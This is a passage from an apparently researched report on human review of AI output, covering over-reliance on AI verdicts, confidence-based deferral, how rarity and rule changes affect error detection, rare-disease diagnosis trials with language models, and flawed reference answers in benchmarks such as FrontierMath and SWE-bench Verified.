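On the rates in the table, the full output gains 6.7 points over the evidence when the AI is right and loses about 19 when it is wrong. The two displays break even when:

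6.7 × *p* = 19 × (1 − *p*)

This gives a *p* of about 0.74. Below that, evidence alone gives higher accuracy, and above it the full output does. This assumes that people would react the same way to easier sentences, which they may not. Still, it agrees with Jain and colleagues' finding that some fuller displays did better than evidence alone where the AI was more confident. A hospital whose AI is right 95% of the time might raise its overall accuracy by showing verdicts, but make reviewers less likely to catch the AI's errors in the other 5% of cases.

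Reducing the AI's help can also remove its benefit. Raters who saw only a list of search results, without selected quotations, scored 68.7%, about the same as unaided raters. Those who saw two opposing arguments scored 64.9%. Neither group showed signs of over-reliance, but they may have ignored the material because it was long and hard to use, in which case the test doesn't show that these displays prevent over-reliance.

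Checking evidence also takes time. Raters were slower with every display than when working alone. They took longest with bare search results, and took much longer with displays that included evidence than with several of the others.

The benefit didn't last either. In a repeat of the experiment with raters who had become more practised, unaided accuracy on the 280 hardest sentences had risen to 74.1%. Showing evidence no longer improved accuracy, and showing the full output with a confidence score lowered it significantly, to 70.0%. Wrong advice could do more harm because these raters now knew more and had more correct answers to be talked out of. A display that helps new staff may therefore hold back the same people some months later, and testing it only once wouldn't reveal the change.

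### Deciding before the AI's view appears

Another remedy for anchoring is to have reviewers commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance on AI.

The experts in *EduPanel* worked in this order, and the planted errors rarely misled them. They revised 21% of their scores on the items with planted errors, and 17% of those revisions moved towards the error, which is about 4% of all their scores on those items. Where the AI was right, they improved 16% of their scores. Dong and colleagues had also told them to verify the AI's output and not to copy it, so the order may not fully explain these results.

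Seeing the AI's view second still seemed to help. On items without planted errors, the experts' average distance from the reference score fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. But the person who set the reference scores had read the AI's comments, which probably tilted those scores towards the AI. Measured against scores based only on the experts' own first ratings, the improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10 points. No group rated the videos twice without AI, so some of the improvement may come from rating them a second time. The experts also agreed more with one another afterwards. Dong and colleagues take this as further evidence that the AI helped, but the AI could equally have pulled them all towards the same scores.

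The main drawback is that advice may arrive too late to be useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software whose suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but barely helped afterwards. Reviewers who hold firmly to a good first answer will also hold to a bad one, and in the cell division video every expert started out wrong.

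Reviewers may also dislike the extra work. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) tested two tools at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company. One showed an AI-written review at the start, and the other answered developers' questions on request. Developers generally preferred to have the AI's review first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The experiment compared preferences, so it doesn't show which order catches more bugs.

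Reviewing a case before seeing the AI's output should be especially useful for preventing a narrowed search, because the AI hasn't yet directed the reviewer's attention. Practising without AI may also help reviewers keep their skills. Sánchez reports a colonoscopy study in which doctors' detection of precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they started using AI routinely. The study compared two periods without a control group, so something other than AI use may explain the decline.

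For the metformin plan, the pharmacist could record one decision for each drug (continue, change or stop) before seeing the AI's comments, without writing a full review. He could then compare his list with the AI's. That would take longer than reading the AI's list alone, but a disagreement about metformin would be hard to miss.

### Warnings, confidence scores and bonuses

Some remedies leave the AI's verdict on the screen and try to change how people treat it. The radiology society RSNA reports that Dratsch suggested showing how probable each AI output is, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions.

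Jain and colleagues tested something close to the first suggestion. Their confidence scores matched the assistant's real accuracy fairly well, and all 280 of the hardest sentences had scores of 62% or less. When the verdict was wrong, people who saw it with a score did significantly worse than unaided raters, while people who saw the verdict alone did somewhat worse, but not significantly so. There is no sign that the score made people more careful. Perhaps people read a score of 60% as a reason to agree, even though it means the AI will be wrong on two in five such sentences.

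Warnings didn't prevent over-reliance either. The raters had read during their training that the assistant made mistakes, and they saw a notice to be careful above its output, but those who saw the full output still over-relied on it. Training in AI also didn't fully protect the physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues. Neither study compared people with and without the warnings or the training, so these measures might have helped somewhat.

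Jain and colleagues tested incentives by offering some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right. The bonus seemed to make unaided raters try harder, and their accuracy on the sentences that the AI got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. But seeing the AI's full output still lowered accuracy on those sentences, with or without the bonus. Raters offered the bonus also worked more slowly, so the institution would pay for the bonus and the extra time without removing the over-reliance on the AI.

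Professional accountability differs from a bonus, and neither experiment can show how it would affect reviewers. A pharmacist who could lose his licence may check more carefully than someone working for an extra hour's pay, or he may find it safer to agree with the hospital's official system.

### Sending only the uncertain cases to people

Another remedy is to divide the cases between people and the AI, so that people don't see the AI's answers. Jain and colleagues ran their AI model 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences, discarded the badly formatted results, and took the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with it as a confidence score. If the score was above 62%, they accepted the AI's verdict. Otherwise they used the majority verdict of several people.

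| Method | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Unaided people (majority verdict) | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with uncertain cases decided by unaided people | 89.3% |
| AI, with uncertain cases decided by people who saw the evidence | 91.3% |

The method worked because people judged 71.3% of the uncertain sentences correctly, compared with 60.5% for the AI. It also saved labour, since people had to judge only 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. The method depends on the AI's confidence predicting its errors well, which it didn't in the study by Xu and colleagues.

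Practice probably contributed to the 91.3% along with the evidence display, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. When practised raters worked with and without the evidence over the same period, the combined scores were 90.5% with it and 90.3% without it. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, which tends to inflate it.

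More accuracy is lost in the cases that no person sees. At 87.7% accuracy, the AI made about 236 errors, and only about 111 of them were among the 280 uncertain sentences. The other 125 or so were high-confidence answers that no person checked. Even if people had judged every uncertain sentence correctly, overall accuracy would have reached only about 93.5%.

Misapplied rules may be especially likely to end up in that group. An AI that has learned to continue metformin in patients who do well on it might give that answer in all 50 runs, because the rule is right for most such patients. The runs would then agree because the rule is familiar, whether or not the AI had checked it against this patient's eGFR of 26. The plan would get a high confidence score, so the pharmacist would never receive it.

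## How does detection change as cases grow more unfamiliar?

An *unfamiliar case* is one that is rare, that falls under a rule that has recently changed, or that has no close precedent. Each can lead a reviewer to miss errors for a different reason. A pharmacist who reads hundreds of sound care plans for every faulty one may stop expecting faults. If the metformin label changed after he trained, he may check the plan against an outdated limit. If a patient has a combination of illnesses that nobody has described, neither he nor the AI has a similar case to compare her with.

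Reviewers clearly miss more of the cases they are looking for when those cases are rare. In one experiment, radiologists missed 30% of a set of cancers when cancers were rare and 12% of the same set when they were common. AI help has improved doctors' diagnoses of rare diseases, but in one trial it also made doctors more confident in the diagnoses they still got wrong. There is much less evidence on how detection changes when rules change or new kinds of case appear.

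### The same cancers in the clinic and the laboratory

The doctors who searched clinical notes for errors and the physicians who cleared their inboxes read different texts, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of rarity. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) avoided this problem by having radiologists read the same mammograms in two settings.

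Researchers chose 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 that didn't. Over nine months, they slipped these into the ordinary screening work of a large academic hospital, where one of 14 radiologists read each case. They added the cases slowly enough that the share of mammograms with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. No radiologist reported recognising a test case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a session of about three hours, knowing it was an experiment.

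| | Cancers missed | Normal mammograms wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Screening work, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory session, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% |

The difference in missed cancers was statistically significant, unlike the difference in false alarms. The radiologists missed 15 cancers during screening. In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of these, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader.

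The two settings differed in more than how common cancer was. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they believe a real patient is waiting. But the clinic may have had distractions that the laboratory didn't. A better-controlled experiment would be very hard to run, because radiologists would notice at once if a tenth of their screening patients had cancer, and a laboratory test with 50 cancers at a rate of 1% would need 5,000 mammograms.

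### Why rare targets are easier to miss

Some of the extra misses come from reasoning that is sensible in most of life. Suppose a faint shadow is ten times as likely on a mammogram with cancer as on a normal one, and that a share *p* of all mammograms show cancer. Then:

probability that the shadow is cancer = 10*p* / (10*p* + 1 − *p*)

If half the mammograms show cancer, the shadow has a 91% chance of being cancer. If 1% do, the chance is about 9%. A radiologist who dismisses such shadows in the clinic will usually be right. But a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary second examination, so a 9% chance may be enough reason to call the patient back.

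Psychologists call this greater reluctance to report a target a criterion shift. Evans and colleagues describe it as the main effect of rarity, and add that people also end their searches sooner when targets are rare. A simple model can separate these two effects. It assumes that each mammogram gives the reader some level of suspicion, and that she flags every mammogram above a threshold *t*. Her levels of suspicion form one bell curve for normal mammograms and another, equally wide, for those with cancer. If the centres of the curves are a distance *d* apart:

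detection rate = Φ(*d* − *t*)

false alarm rate = Φ(−*t*)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*, and *t* is measured from the centre of the curve for normal mammograms. The laboratory results give a *d* of about 1.79 and a *t* of about 0.61. Raising the threshold to 0.84 would reduce false alarms to the clinic's 20% and increase misses from 12% to only about 17%, but the radiologists missed 30%.

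On this model, the radiologists in the clinic were also worse at telling cancers from normal tissue, as one would expect if they stopped searching too soon. The evidence is weak, because the clinic's false alarm rate comes from only ten mammograms. If the true rate were about 10%, a higher threshold would explain all the extra misses. An earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues, which Evans and colleagues cite, found that rarity didn't change how well readers separated the two kinds of image.

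Under either explanation, the results of error-finding experiments are hard to apply to a hospital ward, because the radiologists' results suggest that both detection rate and precision fall when errors are rare. If rarity multiplied a pharmacist's misses by two and a half, as it did for these radiologists, a pharmacist who caught 80% of errors in an experiment would catch only 50% on the ward. These figures are only an illustration, because reading a care plan is a different task from searching an image.

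Laboratory researchers have reduced the effect by showing people a burst of images with many targets before a set with few. Evans and colleagues also suggest using their method for quality control, because it shows how many known cancers a department misses in its normal work. A hospital could do the same with care plans by planting a few faulty ones among the real ones, but it would need a safeguard to keep planted errors from reaching patients. In the mammogram experiment, radiologists learned that a case was a test only if they tried to file a final abnormal report.

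### Diseases that most doctors have never treated

Every radiologist in that experiment knew what breast cancer looks like. With a rare disease, a doctor may not know the signs, so expecting to find something doesn't help much.

*RareBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 physicians from 23 leading Chinese hospitals on 75 real cases of 16 rare diseases. Four physicians diagnosed each case from the patient's record. They put the right disease first 40.7% of the time from memory, and 44.7% when they could consult books and websites about the cases they were unsure of. These physicians, like the outsiders who searched the web for answers to GPQA's science questions, may have needed some idea of the answer before they could look it up.

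GPT-4, working from the same records, put the right disease first in 45.3% of cases, about the same as the physicians with books and websites. When any of the first ten suggestions counted, GPT-4 scored 80.0% and the physicians 52.4%, but this measure favours the model because doctors seldom write down ten possible diagnoses. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

None of the physicians in *RareBench* had AI help. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 42 orthopaedic physicians 40 short case descriptions, each of a different rare disease. The physicians first diagnosed every case alone. Later the same day, they diagnosed the cases again after seeing a main diagnosis and five alternatives from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model.

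| | Alone | With AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 27 intermediate physicians | 42.2% | 68.8% |
| 15 senior physicians | 58.7% | 83.3% |
| AI alone | – | 90% |

All 42 physicians improved, and none changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. This is limited evidence against over-reliance, because the AI's main diagnosis was wrong in only four of the 40 cases, and a physician who had already misdiagnosed those four had no correct answer to abandon.

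The results are more informative about the opposite failure, in which a physician sees the right diagnosis at the top of the AI's list but gives a wrong one. The physicians made 1,680 diagnoses with AI help and got 437 wrong. At most 168 of these mistakes (42 physicians times four cases) can have come from cases where the AI was wrong. The physicians therefore made at least 269 mistakes when the AI's main diagnosis was right, about 18% of those occasions. Some of the mistakes may be a matter of wording, since a diagnosis that was too broad counted as wrong.

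The physicians also reviewed each case a second time, and no group did the second review without AI. Li, Ma and colleagues barred them from consulting other sources between the two rounds, so outside sources can't explain any change in their answers, but thinking again could. The AI's 90% may also overstate its ability, because the descriptions were tidy summaries of each disease's symptoms.

### Who gains from the help

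An earlier study, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), found a larger difference between junior and senior doctors. The researchers recruited 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital, seven at each of four levels of experience. Each physician diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases, first from the admission record alone, then after seeing ten possible diagnoses from OpenAI's o1 model, and finally after reading the model's reasoning.

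Recently qualified physicians and senior doctors from other specialties improved significantly after seeing the list, but the two groups of blood specialists did not. The blood specialists clearly outperformed the others before the AI's help, but afterwards the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant. Adding the model's reasoning brought no significant further improvement.

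The senior orthopaedic physicians, by contrast, gained almost as much as their less experienced colleagues, probably because they weren't specialists in most of the diseases they saw. The cases included inherited muscle and nerve disorders that bring patients to an orthopaedic clinic, and the seniors initially got four in ten diagnoses wrong. The blood specialists were working in their own field and had less room to improve. With only seven physicians in each group, the study could also have been too small to detect a modest gain among the blood specialists.

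A job title is therefore a poor guide to who needs help with an unfamiliar case. A consultant can be a domain expert in most of her patients' conditions but close to a beginner in a disease she last read about as a student.

### More accurate, and more confident when wrong

The best-controlled of these studies is a randomised trial of RaDaR, a language model built for rare diseases. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) developed the model and ran the trial, which they report in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*. They enrolled 84 physicians from 28 hospitals, and 76 completed the trial. Each physician diagnosed five rare-disease cases from their own specialty. All could search the internet, and one of the two groups could also use RaDaR.

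In an unaided first phase, the two groups of physicians got 11.5% and 13.3% of diagnoses right. The physicians were right 28.0% of the time with internet search alone and 49.4% of the time with RaDaR as well, and they took no longer with RaDaR. The difference of 21 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 11 to 32 points, so RaDaR almost certainly helped.

The physicians also rated their confidence in each diagnosis. Among wrong diagnoses, 27.1% came with high confidence in the internet group and 65.9% in the RaDaR group. Since the RaDaR group made fewer mistakes, the number of confident mistakes might still have fallen. In fact it rose, as a calculation from the published rates shows:

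| | Internet search | Internet search and RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Wrong, with high confidence | 19.5% | 33.3% |
| Wrong, with lower confidence | 52.5% | 17.2% |

This matters wherever a doctor's doubt decides whether anyone else looks at the case. If a hospital sent every diagnosis made with lower confidence to a specialist who was always right, mistakes would remain in 19.5% of the internet group's cases and 33.3% of the RaDaR group's. The RaDaR group, which was more accurate by itself, would end up less accurate after referral. No hospital has such a specialist, and the internet group would refer many more patients. But the example shows why a gain in accuracy can disappear when the next check depends on the first reviewer's uncertainty.

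Chen, Zhou and colleagues also calculated each physician's calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, and found it significantly larger in the RaDaR group (0.48 against 0.39). They call the analysis exploratory, and it can't show why the physicians became more confident. The physicians may have taken RaDaR's fluent account of a rare disease as confirmation, or felt reassured that a specialised tool had analysed the case.

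### Diagnosing a patient and reviewing a diagnosis

These rare-disease studies all measure diagnosis. None of the doctors reviewed someone else's decision, so their scores are not detection rates for misapplied rules.

Reviewing a diagnosis is in one respect easier than making one. A reviewer can say that clumsiness doesn't explain a patient's repeated fractures without being able to name the bone disease. Xu and colleagues' lay raters were likewise better at doubting an AI's answer than at supplying the right one. But a reviewer also starts with a plausible, common diagnosis, which gives her a reason to stop looking. The doctors in these studies started with the symptoms instead, and after two or three strange cases they had probably guessed that the rest would be rare too.

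In ordinary practice, a large part of the problem is suspecting a rare disease at all. Chen, Zhou and colleagues traced the records of 113 patients with rare diseases that two Chinese hospitals eventually confirmed. On average, 46 months passed between the first symptoms and the first note in which a doctor suspected the right disease. Almost all the patients had seen doctors elsewhere first, and even at these two hospitals, doctors took an average of 4.5 visits and nearly six months to suspect the right disease.

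The researchers then gave RaDaR the record as it stood at each visit and asked for up to ten possible diseases. It named the right disease before the doctors did in 61% of cases, at the same visit in 26%, and not at all in 13%. The average lead was 1.9 months.

Those figures include the early successes but not the false leads. A list of ten contains at least nine wrong diseases, and a patient with four or five visits could receive dozens of suggestions. Every patient in the analysis had a rare disease, so the analysis doesn't measure how often RaDaR would suggest one for a patient with a common condition. Nearly everyone in a general clinic has a common condition, so that false alarm rate would determine whether doctors there kept reading the lists.

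### When the rule changes after the expert has learned it

Reviewers have too little experience with rare cases. Familiar cases can also cause errors when a rule has changed, because the patient looks ordinary and reviewers immediately think of the response they are used to, which is now wrong.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of Experts*, describe a 1989 experiment in which Frensch and Sternberg had experts and novices play altered versions of the card game bridge against a computer. Novices had more trouble when the game looked different, while experts had more trouble when its deep structure, meaning how play worked, changed. The usual explanation is that experts had practised their old procedures until they became automatic and hard to suppress.

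The experts still outperformed the novices in the altered game, so their larger drop in performance doesn't mean that an organisation should keep its experts away from a rule that has just changed. In a made-up example, an expert's score falls from 80 to 60 after a change, while a novice's falls from 40 to 35. The expert is still the better reviewer, despite a drop four times as large.

Bilalić and colleagues object that altering the rules creates a new game, in which bridge experts are no longer experts. This is fair as a point about the psychology of expertise, because the experiment then shows only that skill transfers imperfectly to a similar activity. The objection is less helpful to a hospital. When a drug's label changes, nobody has experience of the new rule at first, and the pharmacist who knows the old one still has to review that day's prescriptions.

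A pharmacist who remembers an outdated rule makes different mistakes depending on whether the rule was relaxed or tightened. After the FDA relaxed metformin's kidney warning, a pharmacist who remembered the old one would have raised false alarms. If a regulator instead raised the minimum eGFR from 30 to 45, a pharmacist who remembered 30 would pass a patient with an eGFR of 38 and miss a real error. Unlike a missed error, a false alarm at least starts a conversation in which a colleague can mention the new label.

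AI systems may have a similar weakness. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, list outdated knowledge among the problems of medical language models, and they connected their own model to a curated database partly to address this. If a model was trained mostly on older text, its training data presumably contains the old metformin warning many more times than the new one. Giving the model the current label should help, but only if its answer follows the label instead of the old warning.

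### How a familiar answer hides a better one

Psychologists have studied how people stick to familiar methods since 1942, when Abraham Luchins gave people puzzles about measuring water with jugs. Five introductory problems could all be solved by the same long method. The next two could be solved by that method or a much shorter one, which more than 80% of people failed to notice. The problem after those could be solved only by the short method, and 64% of people who had done the introductory problems failed it, compared with 5% of people who hadn't.

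This is called the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set, and chess players show it too. Bilalić and colleagues describe an experiment by Saariluoma in which six players received positions with two solutions, one familiar and one better but less familiar. They chose the better solution only 11% of the time and the familiar one 67% of the time. A matched group of six saw the same positions with one piece moved so that the familiar solution no longer worked. This group found the other solution 69% of the time, so the familiar solution had kept the first group from seeing a better one that was within their ability.

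In experiments by Bilalić and colleagues, a familiar but inferior solution reduced experts to roughly the level of players three standard deviations weaker. The effect was smaller for stronger experts.

Bilalić and colleagues also discuss a study by Wiley that seems to contradict this. Wiley gave people a word-association test with items that were misleading to anyone who knew about baseball, and those who knew the most did worst. Bilalić and colleagues reply that the baseball fans were not experts in word association. They argue that deep knowledge helps people avoid this kind of mistake within their field but misleads them outside it. A rule change is hard to assign to either case. The pharmacist still understands kidneys and metformin, which should help him see why a new limit makes sense, but he is used to looking for the number in the old rule.

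Players in Saariluoma's second group also had an advantage that reviewers lack, because they could try the familiar solution on the altered board, see that it failed, and keep looking. When a care plan continues metformin at an eGFR of 26, the line looks the same as it does for a patient with healthy kidneys. The harm comes later and elsewhere, so the pharmacist's usual check gives him no reason to look again, and he is closer to the players who had a familiar solution that seemed to work.

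These experiments support the idea that experience can make an exception harder to see, but none of them asked people to review someone else's work, and Saariluoma's groups were very small. The experiments also don't show how often experience has this effect on doctors or lawyers. The chess results suggest that the remedy is more expertise.

### Cases the AI has never met

A case that is new to a doctor can be familiar to an AI model, or vice versa. A doctor has seen a few thousand patients closely, while a model has been trained on far more descriptions, but only of diseases that somebody has written about.

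Chen, Zhou and colleagues found that the real case reports in their language model's training data covered only 3.5% of the diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million. To fill the gap, they used other language models to turn databases of known symptoms into invented patient stories. Adding these stories raised coverage of those diseases to 32.8% and made a smaller test version of the model 7.3 percentage points more accurate on them. Nearly 2,000 rare diseases still had no training cases because no database linked them to their symptoms, so a specialist who has treated even one patient with such a disease has seen more cases of it than the training data contained.

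Yu and colleagues ran seven AI models on 158 hospital records and compared the results with the diagnoses that doctors had written at admission. The models' best-placed diagnosis lists tended to miss the same cases that the doctors had diagnosed poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.57. All seven models struggled with the same four diseases. These mostly had fewer publications than the others, and patients' records contained fewer of the terms that point to them. There were exceptions in both directions, including cases where the model was right and the doctor had been pursuing the wrong diagnosis.

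The same study gives some idea of how a human-AI team performs when the AI misses the answer. Yu and colleagues called a response "biased" if the model's list of ten diagnoses left out the right one. Physicians who saw a biased response were far less likely to improve on their first diagnosis. Their odds of staying the same or getting worse were about 46 times as high, although the confidence interval runs from 6 to nearly 5,900. Reading the model's reasoning didn't help.

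Biased output may mislead physicians, as Yu and colleagues conclude, but most of their result would appear even if nobody were misled, because physicians can adopt the right diagnosis from a list only if the list contains it. To show harm, the researchers would need to count the physicians who had the right diagnosis and gave it up, but their measure combines those physicians with others who didn't improve. The physicians rated the biased lists as less useful, but only after learning the true diagnosis, so the ratings don't show that anyone noticed the problem in time.

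### Spotting that a case is new

Disagreement between repeated runs might warn a reviewer that a case is outside the AI's experience. Yu and colleagues asked each model five times per case for a list of ten diagnoses and measured the overlap between the lists, on a scale where 1 means identical. GPT-4o scored 0.152, so its lists had little in common. The more accurate models tended to vary more, except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was fairly accurate and stable.

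The model's guesses may vary because a patient with an obscure blood disease doesn't resemble any well-known pattern. Inconsistent answers might therefore reveal an unfamiliar case, but not an exception that looks routine, as in the metformin error, where a familiar rule could produce the same wrong answer every time. However, Yu and colleagues didn't test the models on common diseases, so we can't tell from their results whether rare ones cause more disagreement.

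In one *RareBench* test, Chen, Wang and colleagues mixed 60 records of patients with rare diseases among 467 records of patients who had common diseases with similar symptoms. GPT-4 chose from 77 diseases and put the right one first 46.1% of the time. But 89% of the patients had common diseases, so a model could get that score even if it mistook every rare disease for a common one with similar symptoms.

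A better test of an AI model would change only the deciding fact, such as the eGFR in the care plan, as Saariluoma did by moving one chess piece. The rare-disease studies all changed the whole case, so a model that failed might have lacked knowledge of the disease or overlooked the deciding fact.

### Why these results don't make a curve

None of these studies gives experts, lay raters and AI-assisted reviewers the same cases and measures how quickly each group gets worse as the cases become more unfamiliar. Evans and colleagues have two data points for one kind of expert, but the setting changed between them. Yu and colleagues compare levels of experience, but only on rare cases. None of the rare-disease experiments included lay raters. Xu and colleagues sorted cases for lay raters by the AI's uncertainty, which isn't the same as how unfamiliar a case is.

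The closest thing to a set of results graded by unfamiliarity covers only AI. Yang and colleagues sorted 4,306 hospital records by how many of the disease's recognised signs an automatic tool found in each. They then counted how often the right disease was among the first five suggestions from their own model, RareSeek-R1, and from Exomiser, an older program that matches lists of signs to diseases.

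| Recognised signs in the record | Cases | RareSeek-R1, full record | Exomiser, all extracted signs | Exomiser, recognised signs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 2,368 | 78.7% | 14.5% | 12.7% |
| 2 to 4 | 1,675 | 81.9% | 13.4% | 36.9% |
| More than 4 | 263 | 84.0% | 13.4% | 42.7% |

RareSeek-R1 scores only about five points lower on the least typical patients than on the most typical. Exomiser's score stays flat when it receives every extracted sign, because irrelevant findings obscure the useful ones. When it receives only the recognised signs, its score rises steeply as their number grows. All three columns use the same cases and grading, and how the score changes with typicality depends on the information the system receives.

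RareSeek-R1's small drop in accuracy on patients with fewer recognised signs also doesn't mean it is accurate on every kind of unfamiliar case. The records came from the hospitals that supplied its training data, and a patient with few recognised signs may still have a revealing scan or test result. Accuracy was similar on 283 records from other hospitals, where its first suggestion was right 71.9% of the time, compared with 68.4% on the main set. It varied much more by type of disease, with the first suggestion right for more than 80% of rare tumours but only 28.6% of rare immune disorders.

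A study of misapplied rules could use several versions of a care plan, each with a less familiar error. Every version would say "continue metformin 1,000 mg twice a day", but the reason to stop the drug would change from a low eGFR to a scan with contrast dye the next morning, then to a limit that changed last month, and finally to a combination of illnesses that the label doesn't mention. Experts and lay raters would review the plans with and without AI help.

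Such a study would need to be large. Distinguishing a detection rate of 80% from one of 60% takes about 80 independent judgements in each group, so comparing four types of reviewer at four levels of unfamiliarity would take about 1,280 judgements of faulty plans. If half the plans were faulty, the study would need about 2,560 judgements in all, which is feasible. The total would rise to about 128,000 if only about 1% of plans were faulty, which was the rate of cancers in the mammogram experiment.

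## How reliable are the reference answers that reviewers are scored against?

Even in a study of that size, somebody would have to decide beforehand which care plans were faulty. The drug label gives the answer for the woman with the eGFR of 26. But if a patient had a combination of illnesses that the label doesn't mention, the researchers would probably ask a panel of pharmacists, then count a reviewer as right whenever she agreed with the panel.

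Scoring experts against a panel's answers is partly circular, because experts share more of the panel's training than lay raters do, so they are more likely to share its mistakes and get credit for them. Suppose a panel judges 100 care plans and gets ten wrong because its members remember an outdated limit. A reviewer who judges all 100 correctly scores 90%. A pharmacist who learned the same outdated limit and makes the same ten mistakes scores 100%, even though his true accuracy is ten points lower than the other reviewer's.

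Tests of medical AI often use reference answers that can contain the same errors as the AI's answers. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 167 datasets that researchers used to test AI on images of the eye. Experienced graders typically set the reference answer from the same image the AI saw, and 17% of the datasets had only one grader. If the photograph doesn't show the damage, the graders and the AI can both miss it, and the study will count the AI as right.

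High scores against expert answers may overstate how well a reviewer will perform in real use. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed managers at a major US hospital as they evaluated five AI tools. All five had scored well against labels from qualified experts, but none met the managers' expectations in practice.

### Mistakes, and rules that don't settle the case

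Two experts may disagree because one of them made a mistake, for example if one pharmacist read the laboratory sheet and the other didn't. They may also disagree because the rule doesn't settle the case, and then neither is mistaken.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described the second situation in *The Concept of Law* (1961), using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it's unclear whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart concluded that a general rule has a core of settled cases and an uncertain edge. Rule-makers can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't decided what they want in cases they never imagined. People who banned vehicles to keep the park quiet may never have considered whether quiet matters more than a child's enjoyment of a toy car, so an official who has to rule on the toy car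 must make that choice for them.

Under the metformin label, an eGFR of 26 is a clear case. A patient with an eGFR of 38 who already takes the drug is a borderline case, because the prescriber has to weigh the benefit against the risk. Two careful pharmacists could reach different decisions about this patient. If the reference answer is "stop", a pharmacist who continues the drug is scored as missing an error that may not exist.

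Another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller, objected that even the core depends on a rule's purpose. He imagined a group that wants to put a working army truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it's doubtful the rule should exclude it. As with Schauer's guide dog, the wording alone may not settle the reference answer.

Hart also explained how an official answer can be final and still be wrong. In a game with a scorer, the scorer's ruling decides the result, but players can still check it against the scoring rule and find a mistake. An expert panel's answer is likewise final for scoring but can be wrong, and a reviewer who correctly disagrees with it is then marked wrong. Where it is unclear whether a rule applies, there may be no independent answer to show which of them is right.

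Researchers can partly separate the two causes by asking the experts for their reasons and showing each what the other noticed. If a pharmacist changes her mind on seeing the eGFR, her first answer was a mistake. If both know the facts and the rule and still disagree, the case is probably borderline, and the study could accept either answer or report such cases separately. This won't always work, because a junior pharmacist may give way to a senior one who is wrong.

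Both causes affect the tests that developers use to compare AI models. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced bad reference answers to mechanical labelling rules, errors copied from older datasets, and ambiguous questions with no single defensible answer. A statistical analysis of models' results flagged suspect items, and 81% of these had a wrong or subjective label, compared with 3% of the rest.

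### Errors in answers that experts had checked

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. More than 60 mathematicians helped to develop it, and other experts checked each problem. At its launch, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20.

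The true error rate was probably much higher. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the corrected version of 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the 350 problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12.

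If errors were as common in the 2024 sample as in the later set, the second reviewers found only about one in eight of them (5% out of 42%). This estimate is rough because the set had changed by then, but it is plausible because a typical problem takes a specialist hours to solve and few reviewers would redo all the work.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models after the correction, while their rankings stayed similar. Some models had presumably lost points for correct answers. The similar rankings are reassuring for comparisons between models, but less so for comparisons between models and experts, because experts wrote the faulty answers.

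OpenAI found similar flaws in two programming benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix a reported bug in real software, and hidden tests serve as the reference answer for whether the fix works. Three software engineers had independently checked each problem before OpenAI released the set of 500 in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaws they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

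About a third of the audited problems had tests that were too strict. In one, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned, so a programmer who fixed the fault but chose another name would fail. OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. But even if every unaudited problem were sound, about 16% of the 500 would be flawed.

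People judged the flaws in that audit, but they used a model's repeated failures to decide where to look. AI did more of the work in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit of SWE-bench Pro, the test that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 of the test's 731 tasks. AI agents then examined these in detail, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed a view before they saw the AI's analysis.

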